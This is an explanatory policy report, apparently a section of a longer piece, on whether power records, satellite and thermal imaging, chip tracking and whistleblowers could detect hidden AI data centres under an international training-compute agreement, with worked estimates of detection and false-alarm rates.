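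Smaller sites are much harder to pick out. There are an estimated 10,000 to 30,000 data centres above 0.1 MW, and millions of ordinary commercial customers use about that much power. Koopmanschap and Barten rate power monitoring by the size of the site, measured in the number of H100s (an NVIDIA chip from 2022) that would match its computing capacity. Converted at their figure of about 1 kW per H100, their ratings are:

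| Facility power | If nobody is hiding the site | If the owner is hiding it |
|---|---|---|
| 100 MW | Works | Partly works |
| 10 MW | Partly works | Fails |
| 1 MW | Partly works | Fails |
| 0.1 MW | Fails | Fails |

These are untested judgements, and Koopmanschap and Barten say the effects of concealment are especially uncertain. If the judgements are roughly right, power records could help enforce a limit of 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP but would be almost useless for enforcing one of 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP, which a 0.2 MW site can reach in 90 days.

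Unlike the CFC-11 producers, a violator could also become harder to detect by dividing the work among many sites. Ten 10 MW data centres use as much electricity as one 100 MW data centre, but an analyst searching customer records would have to recognise each one separately.

### Can a meter distinguish training from serving?

Even a correctly identified AI data centre may be doing nothing that an agreement limits. Serving a model, which means running it to answer users' requests, uses the same chips as training one, and a monthly electricity bill looks the same for either activity. Tanner and colleagues cite estimates that serving accounts for as much as 80–90% of AI computing.

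A meter that takes more frequent readings might distinguish training a model from serving it to users. During training, thousands of chips usually work in step. They calculate for a fraction of a second, then draw less power while they exchange results, and repeat this cycle about once a second. Chips serving a model handle a changing mix of requests, so their power use should vary without a regular rhythm.

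In *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) tested this idea on simulated data centres. The rhythm of a real training run drifts because one slow chip can delay all the others. A standard test for a fixed frequency found 98% of runs when the rhythm was steady but only 23% after moderate drift. They therefore borrowed a method from sonar. It divides five minutes of readings into overlapping 16-second pieces, measures the strength of each frequency in each piece, and looks for a strong frequency that changes only gradually between pieces.

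This method detected at least 96% of training runs and raised a false alarm in 1% of the five-minute periods without a training run. That rate would produce about three false alarms a day at every site, so inspectors would combine evidence over longer periods. The meter had to take at least two readings a second, each averaged over no more than half a second.

The team also tested eight ways an operator might disguise the rhythm. The most effective hid up to 73% of five-minute periods, but over a full day the method still caught at least 87% of the disguised runs, with a false-alarm rate of 0.1%. In small-scale training experiments, the disguise also raised the computing needed to reach the same result by 93–267%.

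These results are promising, but they come from a model of a data centre's power, and the team has not yet tested the method at a real site with many chips. Other equipment with a regular cycle can trigger the detector. A large enough battery could also smooth out the rhythm, which the team did not model. Data centres are already installing batteries because sudden swings in their load strain the grid. The IEA expects them to have 20–25 GW of battery storage by 2030.

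The meter also has to be on the site's own power supply, in a place where the operator cannot tamper with it. Baker and colleagues propose such sensors for AI data centres that inspectors already know about. The sensors could help show that a declared site was serving models as its owner said, but they would not find an undeclared site.

### What happens as chips and algorithms improve?

The power needed for a training run depends on how many operations it takes and how efficiently the chips perform them:

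power = operations needed ÷ (operations per joule × time)

Better chips perform more operations per joule. NVIDIA projects that training one type of very large model in a month will take a quarter as many Rubin chips as GB200 chips. If so, a run that needed 34,000 GB200 chips and 100 MW would need about 8,500 Rubin chips and 21 MW. NVIDIA's projection is for a favourable case, and typical gains may be smaller.

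Better algorithms reduce the number of operations needed to reach a given capability, so a training run below a FLOP limit can produce a model that once required a run above it. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that the limit would have to fall over time, so inspectors would have to find smaller and smaller sites. Suppose better chips and better algorithms each halve the power needed every year. A capability that takes 100 MW today would take 25 MW next year and about 6 MW the year after. At 6 MW, the site would be in the range where Koopmanschap and Barten expect power monitoring to fail against an owner who is hiding it.

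So far, the largest training runs have not become harder to detect, because developers have used efficiency gains to train bigger models. Tanner and colleagues cite an estimate by Anthropic, an AI developer, that training a single leading model will require 5 GW by 2027. Drawing that much power for a full year would use 44 TWh, about 0.4% of China's electricity use in 2025. Power records are therefore more useful for detecting an attempt to overtake the leading developers than an attempt to reproduce what they achieved a few years earlier.

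An agreement that capped the size of training runs would stop the growth in their power use, but efficiency could keep improving. If it did, a violation would need less electricity the longer the agreement lasted. The CFC-11 signal did not weaken in this way, because a tonne released in 2018 raised the atmospheric concentration as much as a tonne released in 1980.

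## Can satellites find AI data centres from their buildings, cooling and heat?

Like air samples, satellite images of a data centre can be collected without the host government's permission. Analysts already use these images to estimate how much power known data centres can draw, usually to within a factor of 1.4, and to judge whether the machines are running. Finding an unannounced data centre is much harder, because each image shows only the place someone chose to look at, and analysts usually decide where to look based on a news report, a permit or a company statement.

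### How do analysts find the sites they study?

Epoch AI publishes a survey of large AI data centres that now covers 99 sites. It has grown quickly:

| Date | Sites | Estimated share of the world's AI computing |
|---|---|---|
| November 2025 | 13 | 15% |
| September 2026 | 86 | 44% |
| December 2026 | 99 | 46% |

According to Epoch AI's *Methodology*, the share is the computing capacity of the surveyed sites divided by a total based on AI chip sales. The 90% range for the latest figure is 30–79%, so at least a fifth of the world's AI computing is probably at sites outside the survey. Most of that computing is unlikely to be secret, because the survey concentrates on the largest sites and on those that opened in 2024 or later, and most of its entries are in the United States.

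Analysts normally start the search with written sources. For example, after reading that Amazon had data centres in Madison County, Mississippi, analysts scanned images of the county and noticed a large area of freshly cleared land. The buildings on it matched an Amazon data centre they had already identified in Indiana. While examining a Meta site in an Ohio business park, they came across data centres belonging to Amazon and Microsoft. Analysts can therefore recognise a data centre without an address, at least when the area is small and the design is familiar.

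Three kinds of equipment help distinguish an AI data centre from a warehouse or factory. Cooling units with fans stand beside the building or on its roof, backup generators appear as rows of rectangular boxes, and a substation connects the site to the grid. A large building surrounded only by trucks and loading areas is more likely to be a warehouse, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*, which tests satellite images of two sites.

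Free images from Europe's Sentinel-2 satellites show cleared land and new buildings at 10 metres per pixel. Recognising the equipment requires a resolution of about 50 cm, and counting small fans requires 30 cm or better. Google Earth's free images are much sharper than Sentinel-2's but may be out of date, so analysts usually have to pay for a recent sharp image.

### From fans to megawatts

A data centre turns nearly all its electricity into heat, so the size of its cooling equipment indicates how much power it can draw. Epoch AI makes the estimate in four steps:

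1. The analyst identifies the type of cooling. An air-cooled chiller is a box with many small fans on top. A cooling tower has fewer, larger fans and cools water by evaporating some of it.
2. The analyst counts the units and their fans, and measures the fans or the floor area of each unit.
3. A statistical model converts these measurements into the amount of heat each unit can remove. The group built the model from the specifications of hundreds of cooling products.
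4. Two formulas convert the total cooling capacity into power:

IT power = capacity of each unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

facility power = IT power × peak PUE

IT power is the power that the computers and their network equipment draw. The cooling overhead accounts for other heat sources, such as power supplies and lighting. Peak PUE (power usage effectiveness) is the ratio of facility power to IT power at full capacity. The group normally assumes a peak PUE of 1.2 for the largest cloud companies, such as Google and Amazon, and 1.4 for everyone else.

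One building at Google's data centre in Omaha, Nebraska, has seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 metres across. The model calculates a cooling capacity of 210.5 MW from these numbers. A permit gives the towers' water flow as 144,480 gallons a minute, which converts to about 212 MW of cooling. If the cooling overhead is 1.1, the building's IT power is 210.5 ÷ 1.1, or about 191 MW, and its facility power is about 230 MW.

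Few estimates will be that close. Product specifications suggest that the true cooling capacity could be half or double the model's figure, depending on how the owner runs the equipment. In practice the model has been more accurate. Where the analysts could compare its result with another estimate, such as one based on the number of chips, it was between 77% and 118% of that figure. But they had used the same data to adjust the model, so it would probably be less accurate at a new site. More broadly, they expect their estimates of IT power to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value 80% of the time, which gives a range of 137–268 MW for the Omaha building.

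Misidentifying the equipment can cause a much larger error. The analysts once calculated 1.5 GW for Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin after mistaking air-cooled condensers for cooling towers. They caught the error because the figure was unrealistic for a building of that size, but they could easily have missed a less extreme one.

Other documents help to catch such errors. American data centres normally need an air-quality permit for their diesel generators, which lists the number of generators and the power each can supply. At OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, the analysts used six sources, including company statements, chip numbers and cooling equipment. These gave estimates of 139–190 MW for each building, and the analysts settled on 147 MW. A government hiding a data centre would not publish permits or chip numbers, so an estimate for a concealed site would have to rely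 mostly on its visible equipment.

### Images do not show the chips

Even an exact power figure would leave the amount of computing uncertain, because it also depends on the chips. Epoch AI usually infers the type of chip from who owns the site and what that company has been buying. Its estimates, expressed as the number of NVIDIA H100 chips with the same computing capacity, vary widely for each megawatt:

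| Site | IT power | H100 equivalents | H100 equivalents per MW |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stargate Abilene, Texas | 824 MW | 1,019,000 | 1,240 |
| New Carlisle, Indiana | 1,037 MW | 818,000 | 790 |
| Bayin Ulanqab, China | 221 MW | 123,000 | 560 |
| Horinger, China | 170 MW | 81,000 | 480 |

The top and bottom rows differ by a factor of 2.6. An analyst who did not know whose chips were in a building would have to allow for at least that much uncertainty, on top of the error in the power estimate.

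Ownership is often unclear even at a publicly known site. Epoch AI's *VNET Bayin Ulanqab* describes the chips there as only "possibly" belonging to the Chinese company ByteDance. The computing estimate for Huawei's Horinger site also depends on a report that about 76% of the racks in the area are occupied, which no image taken from outside could confirm.

The Federation of American Scientists reports that Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz raised this objection in 2024. They argued that images reveal too little about the number and type of chips to be much use for tracking computing power. The federation accepts that images cannot show the chips but considers images valuable for checking construction and broadly estimating capacity. It also suggests photographing a data hall before the roof goes on, when the layout of the foundations may show how many rows of racks the builders plan to install.

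### When images contradicted public statements

Images are most useful when there is a specific claim to check. In October 2024 Khazna, a data-centre builder, announced that work had started on a 100 MW site in Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates. A Sentinel-2 image from the previous day shows disturbed ground inside a new perimeter, which supports the announcement.

On 21 April 2025 Khazna said the "steel structures" were complete. But an image from 3 April shows that builders had not finished the foundations, and the steelwork appeared to be nearing completion only in August. The Federation of American Scientists says the company may have meant something else by the phrase. Khazna also first said the site would be operating by the third quarter of 2025, but later said the initial phase would end in December 2026.

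The federation's other case is Colossus, a data centre built by the AI company xAI in Memphis, Tennessee. Its permits allowed 15 temporary gas turbines, but photographs from spring 2025 showed 35. After public complaints, xAI began to remove the extra turbines, and in July it received approval for 15 permanent ones. A satellite image from October shows 12.

The photographs that revealed the extra turbines came from an aeroplane. The federation says satellite images could have shown them too, but either way someone had to know which site to photograph and how many turbines its permits allowed. At Colossus and Ajman, people used images to check what a company had declared about a known location. Images would be similarly useful under an AI agreement that required governments to declare their data centres and describe the equipment.

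The federation also used images to make a rough check of the power supply at Colossus. A new substation there looked about the same size as one whose capacity the local utility had given as 150 MW, so the federation inferred a similar capacity, which the utility's plans confirmed. The estimates from cooling equipment were less precise, at roughly 200–500 MW for the whole site, compared with a published figure of 300 MW.

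### Is the data centre running?

A finished building may stand idle for months while its owner waits for chips or electricity. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* shows how analysts look for signs of activity. Many satellites record different colours at slightly different moments, so a spinning fan can leave coloured smears in the image. Cooling towers may also produce visible clouds of water vapour.

| Image date | Evidence | Conclusion |
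|---|---|---|
| 24 February 2025 | Building 1 is structurally complete | Not yet counted as running |
| 11 June 2025 | Coloured smears on some of Building 1's fans | Building 1 is running, at 42 MW |
| 5 March 2026 | Vapour above Building 1, but a crane and no vapour above Building 4 | Building 4 is not at full capacity |
| 12 May 2026 | Smears on Building 4's fans and cars outside | Total is 87 MW |
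| 18 August 2026 | Smears on Building 5's fans | Total is 170 MW |

Spinning fans are good evidence that a building is producing heat. A lack of visible vapour is weaker evidence that it is idle, because vapour can be invisible in warm, dry air. None of these signs shows how heavily the computers are being used. The megawatt figures are capacities, and Epoch AI says average power use is typically 60–80% of capacity.

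The dates are also uncertain. The first two images in the table are 107 days apart, so Building 1 could have been running for more than three months before anyone saw its fans turning, long enough for a 90-day training run. Globaia's *The Build-out*, which charts the survey's data over time, marks the dates each site was observed and treats the line between them as inference. More frequent images would narrow the gaps, but analysts have to decide which sites are worth the cost.

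### What can thermal images add?

Thermal cameras offer another way to tell whether equipment is running. Every surface emits infrared radiation, and the total rises with the fourth power of its absolute temperature. A surface at 32 °C (305 kelvin) therefore emits about 7% more than one at 27 °C (300 kelvin):

(305 ÷ 300)<sup>4</sup> ≈ 1.07

Data centres release a lot of heat for their size. At full load, Ajman would release 100 MW from a footprint of 100,000 m², or 1,000 watts per square metre, about as much as strong midday sunlight. Most of that heat would leave in warm air or water vapour, which a thermal camera detects poorly, so the camera would mainly record the surfaces of chillers, transformers and other working equipment. A well-insulated roof might look no warmer than neighbouring roofs.

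Night is usually the best time to look for heat from a data centre. The Sun warms every roof during the day, but after dark an ordinary roof cools while working equipment stays warm. Wind and rain can cool the equipment's surfaces, and thick cloud blocks infrared light.

Resolution used to be the main obstacle. The Landsat-8 satellite has a thermal resolution of 100 metres (Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser, 2026, *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?*). At that resolution, the Ajman site would cover about ten pixels, enough to show a warm patch but not to identify its source. HotSat-2, a commercial satellite launched in March 2026, has a resolution of 3.5 metres and takes images by day and night. The same site would cover about 8,000 of its pixels, so an analyst could distinguish a row of chillers from the roof beside it.

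There is still little published evidence of what HotSat-2 can establish about data centres. The Federation of American Scientists expects useful signatures to be visible at that resolution, but leaves testing this to future research. SatVu's *Thermal eyes on global data-centre expansion* (2026), a sales article from the satellite's operator, uses a bitcoin mine in Texas as its example. Heat alone would not distinguish such a mine from an AI data centre.

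The clearest published results come from drones. GIJN's *Techniques for Investigating Data Centers*, a guide for journalists, describes how the news organisation Floodlight flew a thermal camera near an xAI power plant in Mississippi. The images showed more than a dozen gas turbines running without a permit. A state regulator approved them the following month. Turbine exhaust is much hotter than the air from a chiller, so the images do not show that a satellite could detect an ordinary cooling system.

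Epoch AI also uses thermal images from drones to help determine when data centres start operating, but a drone has to fly close to the site. Even in the United States, Floodlight's reporter needed a licence, flying practice, permits and a legal place to take off. Inspectors could not expect to fly one over a country that was hiding a data centre.

Temperature by itself also gives a poor measure of how much power a site is using. For a cooler that works by blowing air:

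heat removed = mass of air per second × heat capacity of air × rise in temperature

If the fans move twice as much air, the same heat warms it half as much. A cooler casing could therefore mean that the computers are doing less work or that the fans are turning faster. Thermal images are better for showing that equipment is on than for measuring its load.

### Could a wide search find an unannounced site?

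The Federation of American Scientists considers ordinary satellite images poorly suited to finding data centres from scratch. Price is part of the problem. Commercial images cost from about $15 to several hundred dollars per square kilometre, so one complete set covering 10 million km², roughly the area of China, would cost at least $150 million. A government could afford that, and many have their own satellites. It would be cheaper to look for new construction in free Sentinel-2 images and buy sharper images only of suspicious sites.

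Telling data centres apart from other buildings is harder. Suppose a country has 100,000 large industrial buildings, and ten of them are undeclared AI data centres. If analysts recognise nine of the ten but also mistake 1% of the other buildings for data centres, they will have nine real sites and about 1,000 false alarms. They would need other information to decide which to investigate. The federation describes automated detection as still mostly an idea, partly because data centres are hard to distinguish systematically from other industrial sites.

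Data centres vary in appearance even when nobody is trying to hide them. Amazon's standard design has no obvious cooling fans outside, yet Epoch AI says that one building can hold tens of thousands of AI chips. Some chillers are indoors, and so are many substations in China and the United Arab Emirates. Meta's Prometheus data centre in Ohio combines weatherproof tents, rented space and conventional buildings, according to 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters*.

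AI data centres also resemble those used for ordinary computing, such as storing files or running websites. The best visible clue is a large amount of cooling for the size of the building, because AI chips produce so much heat in a small space. At Horinger, Epoch AI counts two of the campus's three zones as suitable for AI and excludes the third because it lacks that much cooling. The clue is less reliable if an owner spreads the chips thinly through a large building, which then needs no unusual cooling.

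Small sites are the hardest to recognise. The federation's methods are meant for data centres of at least 50–100 MW, and Epoch AI acknowledges that many sites below 100 MW could be missing from its survey. A 90-day run of 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP on Rubin chips would need 200 MW, which is large enough for these methods. A run of the same length at 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP would need 20 MW, and a data centre of that size could fit into an existing commercial or industrial building with little change to the building's appearance.

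Many sites are roughly that size. *AI Data Center Build Advances at Full Speed* (Arnold, 2026), an analysis for the research company BloombergNEF, counts 831 data centres under construction worldwide at the end of September 2025, with a combined capacity of just over 23 GW, or an average of about 28 MW each. The count includes data centres for ordinary computing, so an analyst looking for a 20 MW AI site would have to rule out hundreds of lawful projects, as well as existing data centres.

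The chance of finding a concealed data centre could be much lower than the survey's 46% coverage. The survey mostly covers sites that companies announced, journalists reported or local governments licensed. A concealed site would lack most of these leads, and its builders could avoid the features that analysts look for.

A fairer test would give analysts images of a large region, without any news reports or permits, and count how many of its known data centres they found. Neither Epoch AI nor the Federation of American Scientists reports such a test. Even a good result would apply only to data centres whose owners had not tried to hide them.

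Adding up the known sites would not reveal a hidden one either, because a 100 MW site is far smaller than the uncertainty in the survey's coverage. The CFC-11 measurements gave a worldwide total before anyone knew where the emissions were coming from, whereas analysts using satellite images can add up only the sites they have already found.

### Where could a government hide one?

Teague and colleagues examined an extreme case, a secret underwater data centre with the computing capacity of 100,000 H100 chips. It would draw about 150–200 MW and release its heat into the sea. The resulting rise in temperature depends on how much water flows past:

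temperature rise = heat released ÷ (heat capacity of water × current speed × width × depth of mixing)

If the site releases 200 MW of heat across a width of 100 metres, and the heat mixes through 10 metres of water, a current of only 0.17 metres a second would keep the temperature rise to 0.3 °C. That is about the size of natural variations in the sea's surface temperature. Coastal currents are usually faster, so the rise would usually be smaller. A slightly smaller site with a wider layout could warm a calm lake by 0.7–2.4 °C, which would be easier to notice.

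Satellites have tracked warm water from a South Korean nuclear plant for up to 100 km. That plant had a capacity of about 5,900 MW and released its heat at the surface from a single point. Data-centre pods on the seabed would release much less heat, which would spread out before it reached the surface. HotSat-2's sharper images would not help, because its sensor works at the wrong wavelengths for measuring absolute sea temperatures.

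Satellites would have a better chance of finding the site during construction. About 60 ships can lay submarine cables, and perhaps 20–30 of them can handle power cables of the necessary size. These ships carry transponders that report their positions. If a crew switched its transponder off, radar satellites could still detect the ship at night or through cloud.

Repairs would create further opportunities for detection. When Meta trained its Llama 3 model on 16,384 H100 chips, training was unexpectedly interrupted 419 times in 54 days, or about once every three hours. If failures increase in proportion to the number of chips, a site with 100,000 would have one about every half hour. The operator could install spare equipment to work around many of them, but this would be very expensive, and regular visits by repair ships might reveal the site.

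Teague and colleagues conclude that a government would find it easier to hide a data centre on land than on the seabed. It could use a mine or cavern, generate its own electricity and pass off the digging as ordinary mining. Using an existing industrial building would be simpler still, because the chips could arrive in normal deliveries and staff coming and going would surprise nobody. Once running, such a building might be easier to detect than pods on the seabed, but analysts would first need a reason to look at it.

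## Could several weaker signals together do what the air measurements did?

Air samples gave an independent worldwide total for CFC-11, but chip factories, electricity use and satellite images provide no such total for AI computing. Combined with chip records, site visits and information from people, these signals could still give inspectors good reasons to investigate a large hidden data centre. But they would raise many false alarms, and a training run could finish before anyone followed up the genuine alarm.

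### From a gap to an inspection

Comparing governments' declarations with an independent estimate of CFC-11 gave the treaty's experts, campaigners and the Chinese government a reason to investigate, even though it did not show who was responsible.

An AI agreement could start from a similar comparison, using chips instead of gas. Koopmanschap and Barten cite Epoch AI's 2025 figures for the world's AI chips:

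| AI chips | Number |
|---|---|
| Produced worldwide | 20.2 million |
| Traced to the company that owns them | 15.7 million |
| Attributed to China, but to no particular company | 1.1 million |
| Belonging to other small or unknown owners | 3.4 million |

They expect researchers could trace much of the remaining 4.5 million chips with more work, leaving about a million unaccounted for. That million would be a rough upper limit on the size of the largest hidden data centre. Many of the missing chips may belong to ordinary companies that nobody had a reason to list, so the gap is not evidence of a violation. The gap is also far larger than a violation needs to be, since a million chips could fill 200 sites of 5,000 each.

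Inspectors would therefore need a procedure for following up a gap. Baker and colleagues suggest steps that become more demanding if doubts remain:

1. The inspecting body asks for an explanation. Studies of arms control recommend a permanent commission of experts to deal with such questions.
2. It concentrates its usual methods on the suspicious company or site, for example by interviewing more staff or checking more chips.
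3. It uses methods that the agreement would not normally allow, and may eventually read the developer's code.
4. In extreme cases, it demands that the country switch off some or all of its AI data centres during the investigation.
5. The other parties impose part of a penalty, so that a government cannot gain by committing many small, ambiguous violations.

The Montreal Protocol's members have mostly stayed at the first step over HFC-23, and they cannot inspect a country uninvited. The Chemical Weapons Convention, by contrast, allows short-notice inspections of any site in any member country, and the host has no right to refuse (Scher, 2026, *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*). No country has yet used this power.

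The treaty banning nuclear tests, which is not yet in force, would also let a member request an inspection. According to Wasil and colleagues, the inspection could cover up to 1,000 km². The CFC-11 measurements pointed to two provinces that together cover more than 300 times that area, so inspectors would have needed other evidence to decide where to go.

### How three proposals combine the evidence

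Wasil and colleagues describe ten methods and sort them by how much cooperation they need. Other countries could use five without the suspected country's permission: remote sensing, whistleblowers, energy monitoring, customs records and financial intelligence. Three require the country to let inspectors visit data centres, chip factories and AI developers. The last two require new kinds of chips, which would report their location or any forbidden use.

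Proponents of a "Swiss cheese" model of verification expect every method to have gaps and hope that other methods will cover them. A satellite cannot see an underground data centre, for example, but the site still needs electricity. If an area's electricity use looks suspicious, customs records may show whether high-performance computers went there. A whistleblower's report could trigger an inspection and guide inspectors to the evidence.

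Scher and Thiergart rely mainly on tracking chips, with a registry that inspectors would check by sampling. Intelligence agencies would also look for secret data centres, but Scher and Thiergart expect these to be easy to hide. A government could divide 100,000 H100 chips among 20 sites, each drawing about 6 MW, roughly as much as 5,500 American homes. They argue that a government determined to cheat could afford this even if it raised the cost of a training run by 30%.

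Baker and colleagues start by dividing the problem into four claims that inspectors have to check:

- Developers describe their declared computing accurately.
- The declared computing follows the rules.
- Declared data centres do no large-scale undeclared computing.
- Nobody has a hidden data centre, or a large scattered collection of chips, that could be used to break the rules.

A government that wants to cheat will choose whichever claim inspectors are worst at checking. If inspectors would catch a false declaration 95% of the time but a hidden data centre only 30% of the time, their overall chance of catching the cheating is about 30%, and better power meters at declared sites would not raise it.

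To avoid such a weak point, Baker and colleagues propose six "layers", each of which could eventually check all four claims. Three are technical: security features inside chips, devices that intercept data passing between chips, and sensors that measure quantities such as power. The other three are whistleblower programmes, staff interviews and national intelligence.

Baker and colleagues class satellite images and inspections of suspected sites as supplements to the six, because a determined government could evade them. But disguising a data centre or building it underground takes more money and more people, any of whom might reveal it. Large AI projects already involve many people. OpenAI credited 287 contributors to GPT-4, Meta credited 529 for Llama 3, and Google DeepMind credited 1,254 for Gemini.

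The three proposals largely agree about which methods are ready:

| Proposal | Closest to ready | Needs more work |
|---|---|---|
| Wasil and colleagues | Whistleblowers, customs records, financial intelligence, satellite images | Standards for inspections, linking energy use to AI training, chips that report their location or use |
| Scher and Thiergart | A chip registry and inspections of declared data centres | Secure location reporting by chips, at least two years away, and most other technical methods |
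| Baker and colleagues | Whistleblower programmes, interviews, national intelligence | All three technical layers |

Most of the methods in the middle column depend on someone disclosing information or on a government opening its records and buildings. Satellite imaging is the only physical measurement in that column that outsiders can make on their own.

### What have studies in 2026 added?

Koopmanschap and Barten compared these three proposals with five others. They divide enforcement into three tasks: tracking new chips, controlling chips at known sites and finding hidden sites. They expect the tracking and control of chips to keep working even if an agreement has to limit smaller and smaller training runs. They expect the search for hidden sites to fail first.

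They conclude that inspectors could find most sites above about 10 MW if nobody were hiding them. Part of their evidence is a test of software that recognises data centres in satellite images. The software found every data centre above 10 MW in its sample but missed all four smaller ones. They cannot rule out deliberately hidden sites with the computing capacity of 10,000 to 100,000 H100s. They acknowledge that the 10 MW figure relies on a single analysis and that intelligence agencies may be able to do better.

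Their study also suggests that the search would be easier if every new chip went to a monitored site. The hidden stock could not grow, so inspectors would have to find hidden chips only once, when the agreement begins. Tracking new chips would reduce the need for remote signals over time, but it would not help find chips that a government had hidden before the agreement.

In a 2026 paper, Scher considers a harder case, an agreement that also bans research into better AI algorithms. Scher cites a finding that researchers developed about half of the innovations used in two leading models, Llama 3 and China's DeepSeek-V3, with the equivalent of fewer than eight H100 chips. Because Scher considers such small clusters "effectively undetectable", the paper's methods for exposing covert projects rely mainly on people, through whistleblowers, intelligence work, interviews, search warrants and sting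 operations. Scher suggests paying whistleblowers, as the US Securities and Exchange Commission does. The commission gives them 10–30% of the penalties it collects and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010.

The work on underwater data centres supports Baker and colleagues' argument that evasion creates new evidence. A data centre on the seabed would be hard to see from space, but current designs need a pressure-resistant steel hull. Teague and colleagues estimate that only about 14–17 countries can build full-sized submarines, which means few shipyards have experience with such hulls, and satellites can monitor those shipyards.

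These studies rely on analysis rather than trials. In 2024 Wasil and colleagues called for exercises in which one side plans how to hide a data centre and the other works out how to find it. These exercises could provide some of the detection rates that the calculations below have to assume.

### Do weak signals add up?

Suppose a country has a hidden data centre. Satellite images have a 40% chance of exposing it, electricity records 30% and customs records 20%. If each method succeeds or fails independently of the others, the chance that at least one succeeds is:

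1 − (0.6 × 0.7 × 0.8) = 0.66, or 66%

The combined detection rate is lower if the methods fail for the same reason. Suppose half of all hidden data centres are in old mines, with their own generators and smuggled chips, and none of the three methods can find them. To keep their overall success rates of 40%, 30% and 20%, the methods must find 80%, 60% and 40% of the remaining sites. Together they find 95% of those, but only 48% of all hidden sites.

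In the worst case, electricity and customs records expose only sites that satellite images would have exposed anyway, and the total stays at 40%. In the best case, each method finds sites that the others miss, and the total reaches 90%. Wasil and colleagues' Swiss cheese model is meant to achieve the best case, but it works only if the methods miss different sites.

Some pairs of methods would probably fail together. A government running a secret project may be able to falsify both its electricity and customs records. Other pairs complement each other. On-site generators keep a data centre out of the utility's records, but the generators are visible in satellite images. A whistleblower may come forward even if the government has hidden the building well.

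Inspectors should therefore look for methods with different weaknesses, even if some are less effective on their own. Adding an independent method with a 20% success rate to the satellite images raises the combined success rate from 40% to 52%, but a method with a 30% success rate adds nothing if it finds only sites that the images already showed. Similarly, the evidence for the rise in CFC-11 emissions was convincing because no single error could easily explain all of it.

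### How many innocent sites would look suspicious?

Suppose the country also has 1,000 legitimate sites that use a lot of power, such as factories, cold stores and ordinary data centres. If the combined methods wrongly flag 5% of them, inspectors will have 50 false positives. With one hidden data centre and a 66% chance of flagging it, any given flagged site has only about a 1.3% chance of being the hidden one, which would justify asking questions but not making an accusation.

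The problem is worse if each of the three methods has its own 5% error rate. Inspectors can reduce the number of false alarms by waiting until several methods agree, but they will then miss most hidden sites. If all the errors are independent, the results are:

| When inspectors investigate | Chance of flagging the hidden site | Innocent sites flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Any one method flags a site | 66% | 143 |
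| At least two methods flag it | 21% | 7 |
| All three methods flag it | 2% | Usually none |

Visiting every suspect could take years. The New START nuclear treaty, which Wasil and colleagues cite as a precedent, allowed 18 on-site inspections a year. At that rate, visiting 50 suspects would take nearly three years, and visiting 143 would take about eight.

Inspectors could save time by starting with quicker checks, such as asking a factory for evidence of what it makes. If these cleared 90% of the innocent suspects, only five of the 50 would need a visit. But the owner of a hidden data centre would also supply evidence, and a good forgery might remove the one guilty site from the list.

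The atmospheric scientists largely avoided this problem because they tested a single worldwide total. Their corrected estimate of the rise had a 3% chance of error. Testing 1,000 sites separately with that same chance of error would produce about 30 false alarms.

### How quickly would a warning have to come?

Exposing the rise in CFC-11 emissions took about five years, but the damage built up slowly, and ending production prevented most of the harm that continuing it would have caused.

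A prohibited training run might last only a few months. It produces a file of numbers, called weights, which is all a developer needs to run the model on suitable computers. Baker and colleagues suggest that a large model's weights may take up terabytes, which would fit on a few ordinary storage drives. Someone could copy them to another country before inspectors arrived, and closing the data centre would not remove the copies.

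A 66% chance of detection is less reassuring if it covers a whole year of searching. If that chance is spread evenly through the year, inspectors have only a 24% chance of finding the site during a 90-day run.

Noticing the preparations for training would give more time to respond. A large data centre can take a year or more to build, and chips may go missing from the records before anyone switches them on. Remote signals and chip records are therefore most useful before training begins. A government that put chips it already owned into an existing building would give much less warning.

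Delay also makes later violations easier. Scher and Thiergart cite estimates that better algorithms reduce the computing needed for a given capability by a factor of about 3 each year, while chips perform about 1.6 times as many operations for the same energy. Together, these trends reduce the power needed by a factor of 4.8 a year. For a capability that takes 100 MW when an agreement begins, the result would be:

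| Time since the agreement began | Power needed for the same capability |
|---|---|
| 1 year | 21 MW |
| 2 years | 4.3 MW |
| 5 years | 0.04 MW |

After five years, the time it took to expose the CFC-11 violation, the work would need only about 40 kilowatts. No method for finding data centres by their power use or cooling could pick out a site that small. These figures apply only if the estimated rates continue, and an agreement might slow both trends, especially if it restricted research.

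In its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, estimated that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. It also estimated that AI's own contribution to the research probably accounted for most of the acceleration. Mowshowitz's commentary on the assessment, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), gives the range of uncertainty as about 1.3 to 3 times the earlier rate. (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems develop better AI systems.) At double the earlier pace, a six-month delay in finding a violation allows as much progress as a one-year delay would have before.

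A secret project would probably advance more slowly than Anthropic, which can hire openly and use large amounts of computing power. Scher guesses that a ban on frontier AI research would reduce the total effort to between 1% and 10% of its previous level, but calls this figure speculative. AI systems that do research could make up for some of the missing staff. There would then also be fewer potential whistleblowers, which would weaken whistleblowing as a way to detect violations, one of the few methods that all three proposals consider nearly ready.

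### Is large-scale computing too big to hide?

The argument that several weaker signals could together be enough rests on the amount of equipment, power and labour a large data centre needs. Koopmanschap and Barten think a government would struggle to hide 100,000 H100s, though they cannot rule it out. Buying that many chips would also attract attention, because one company, TSMC, makes almost all advanced AI processors. Wasil and colleagues argue that the electricity use and heat of a large data centre are hard to conceal. Even Scher and Thiergart, who favour tracking chips, accept that a search might work if an agreement covered only data centres with more than 50,000 chips.

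Others doubt that remote signals can replace access to chips and sites. Scher and Thiergart cite a 2024 estimate that more than 80% of data centre power is used for work other than AI, so a search based on power use would lead inspectors to many sites with no AI chips. To find out what the chips in a building are doing, inspectors need measurements from inside, records they can check or people willing to talk.

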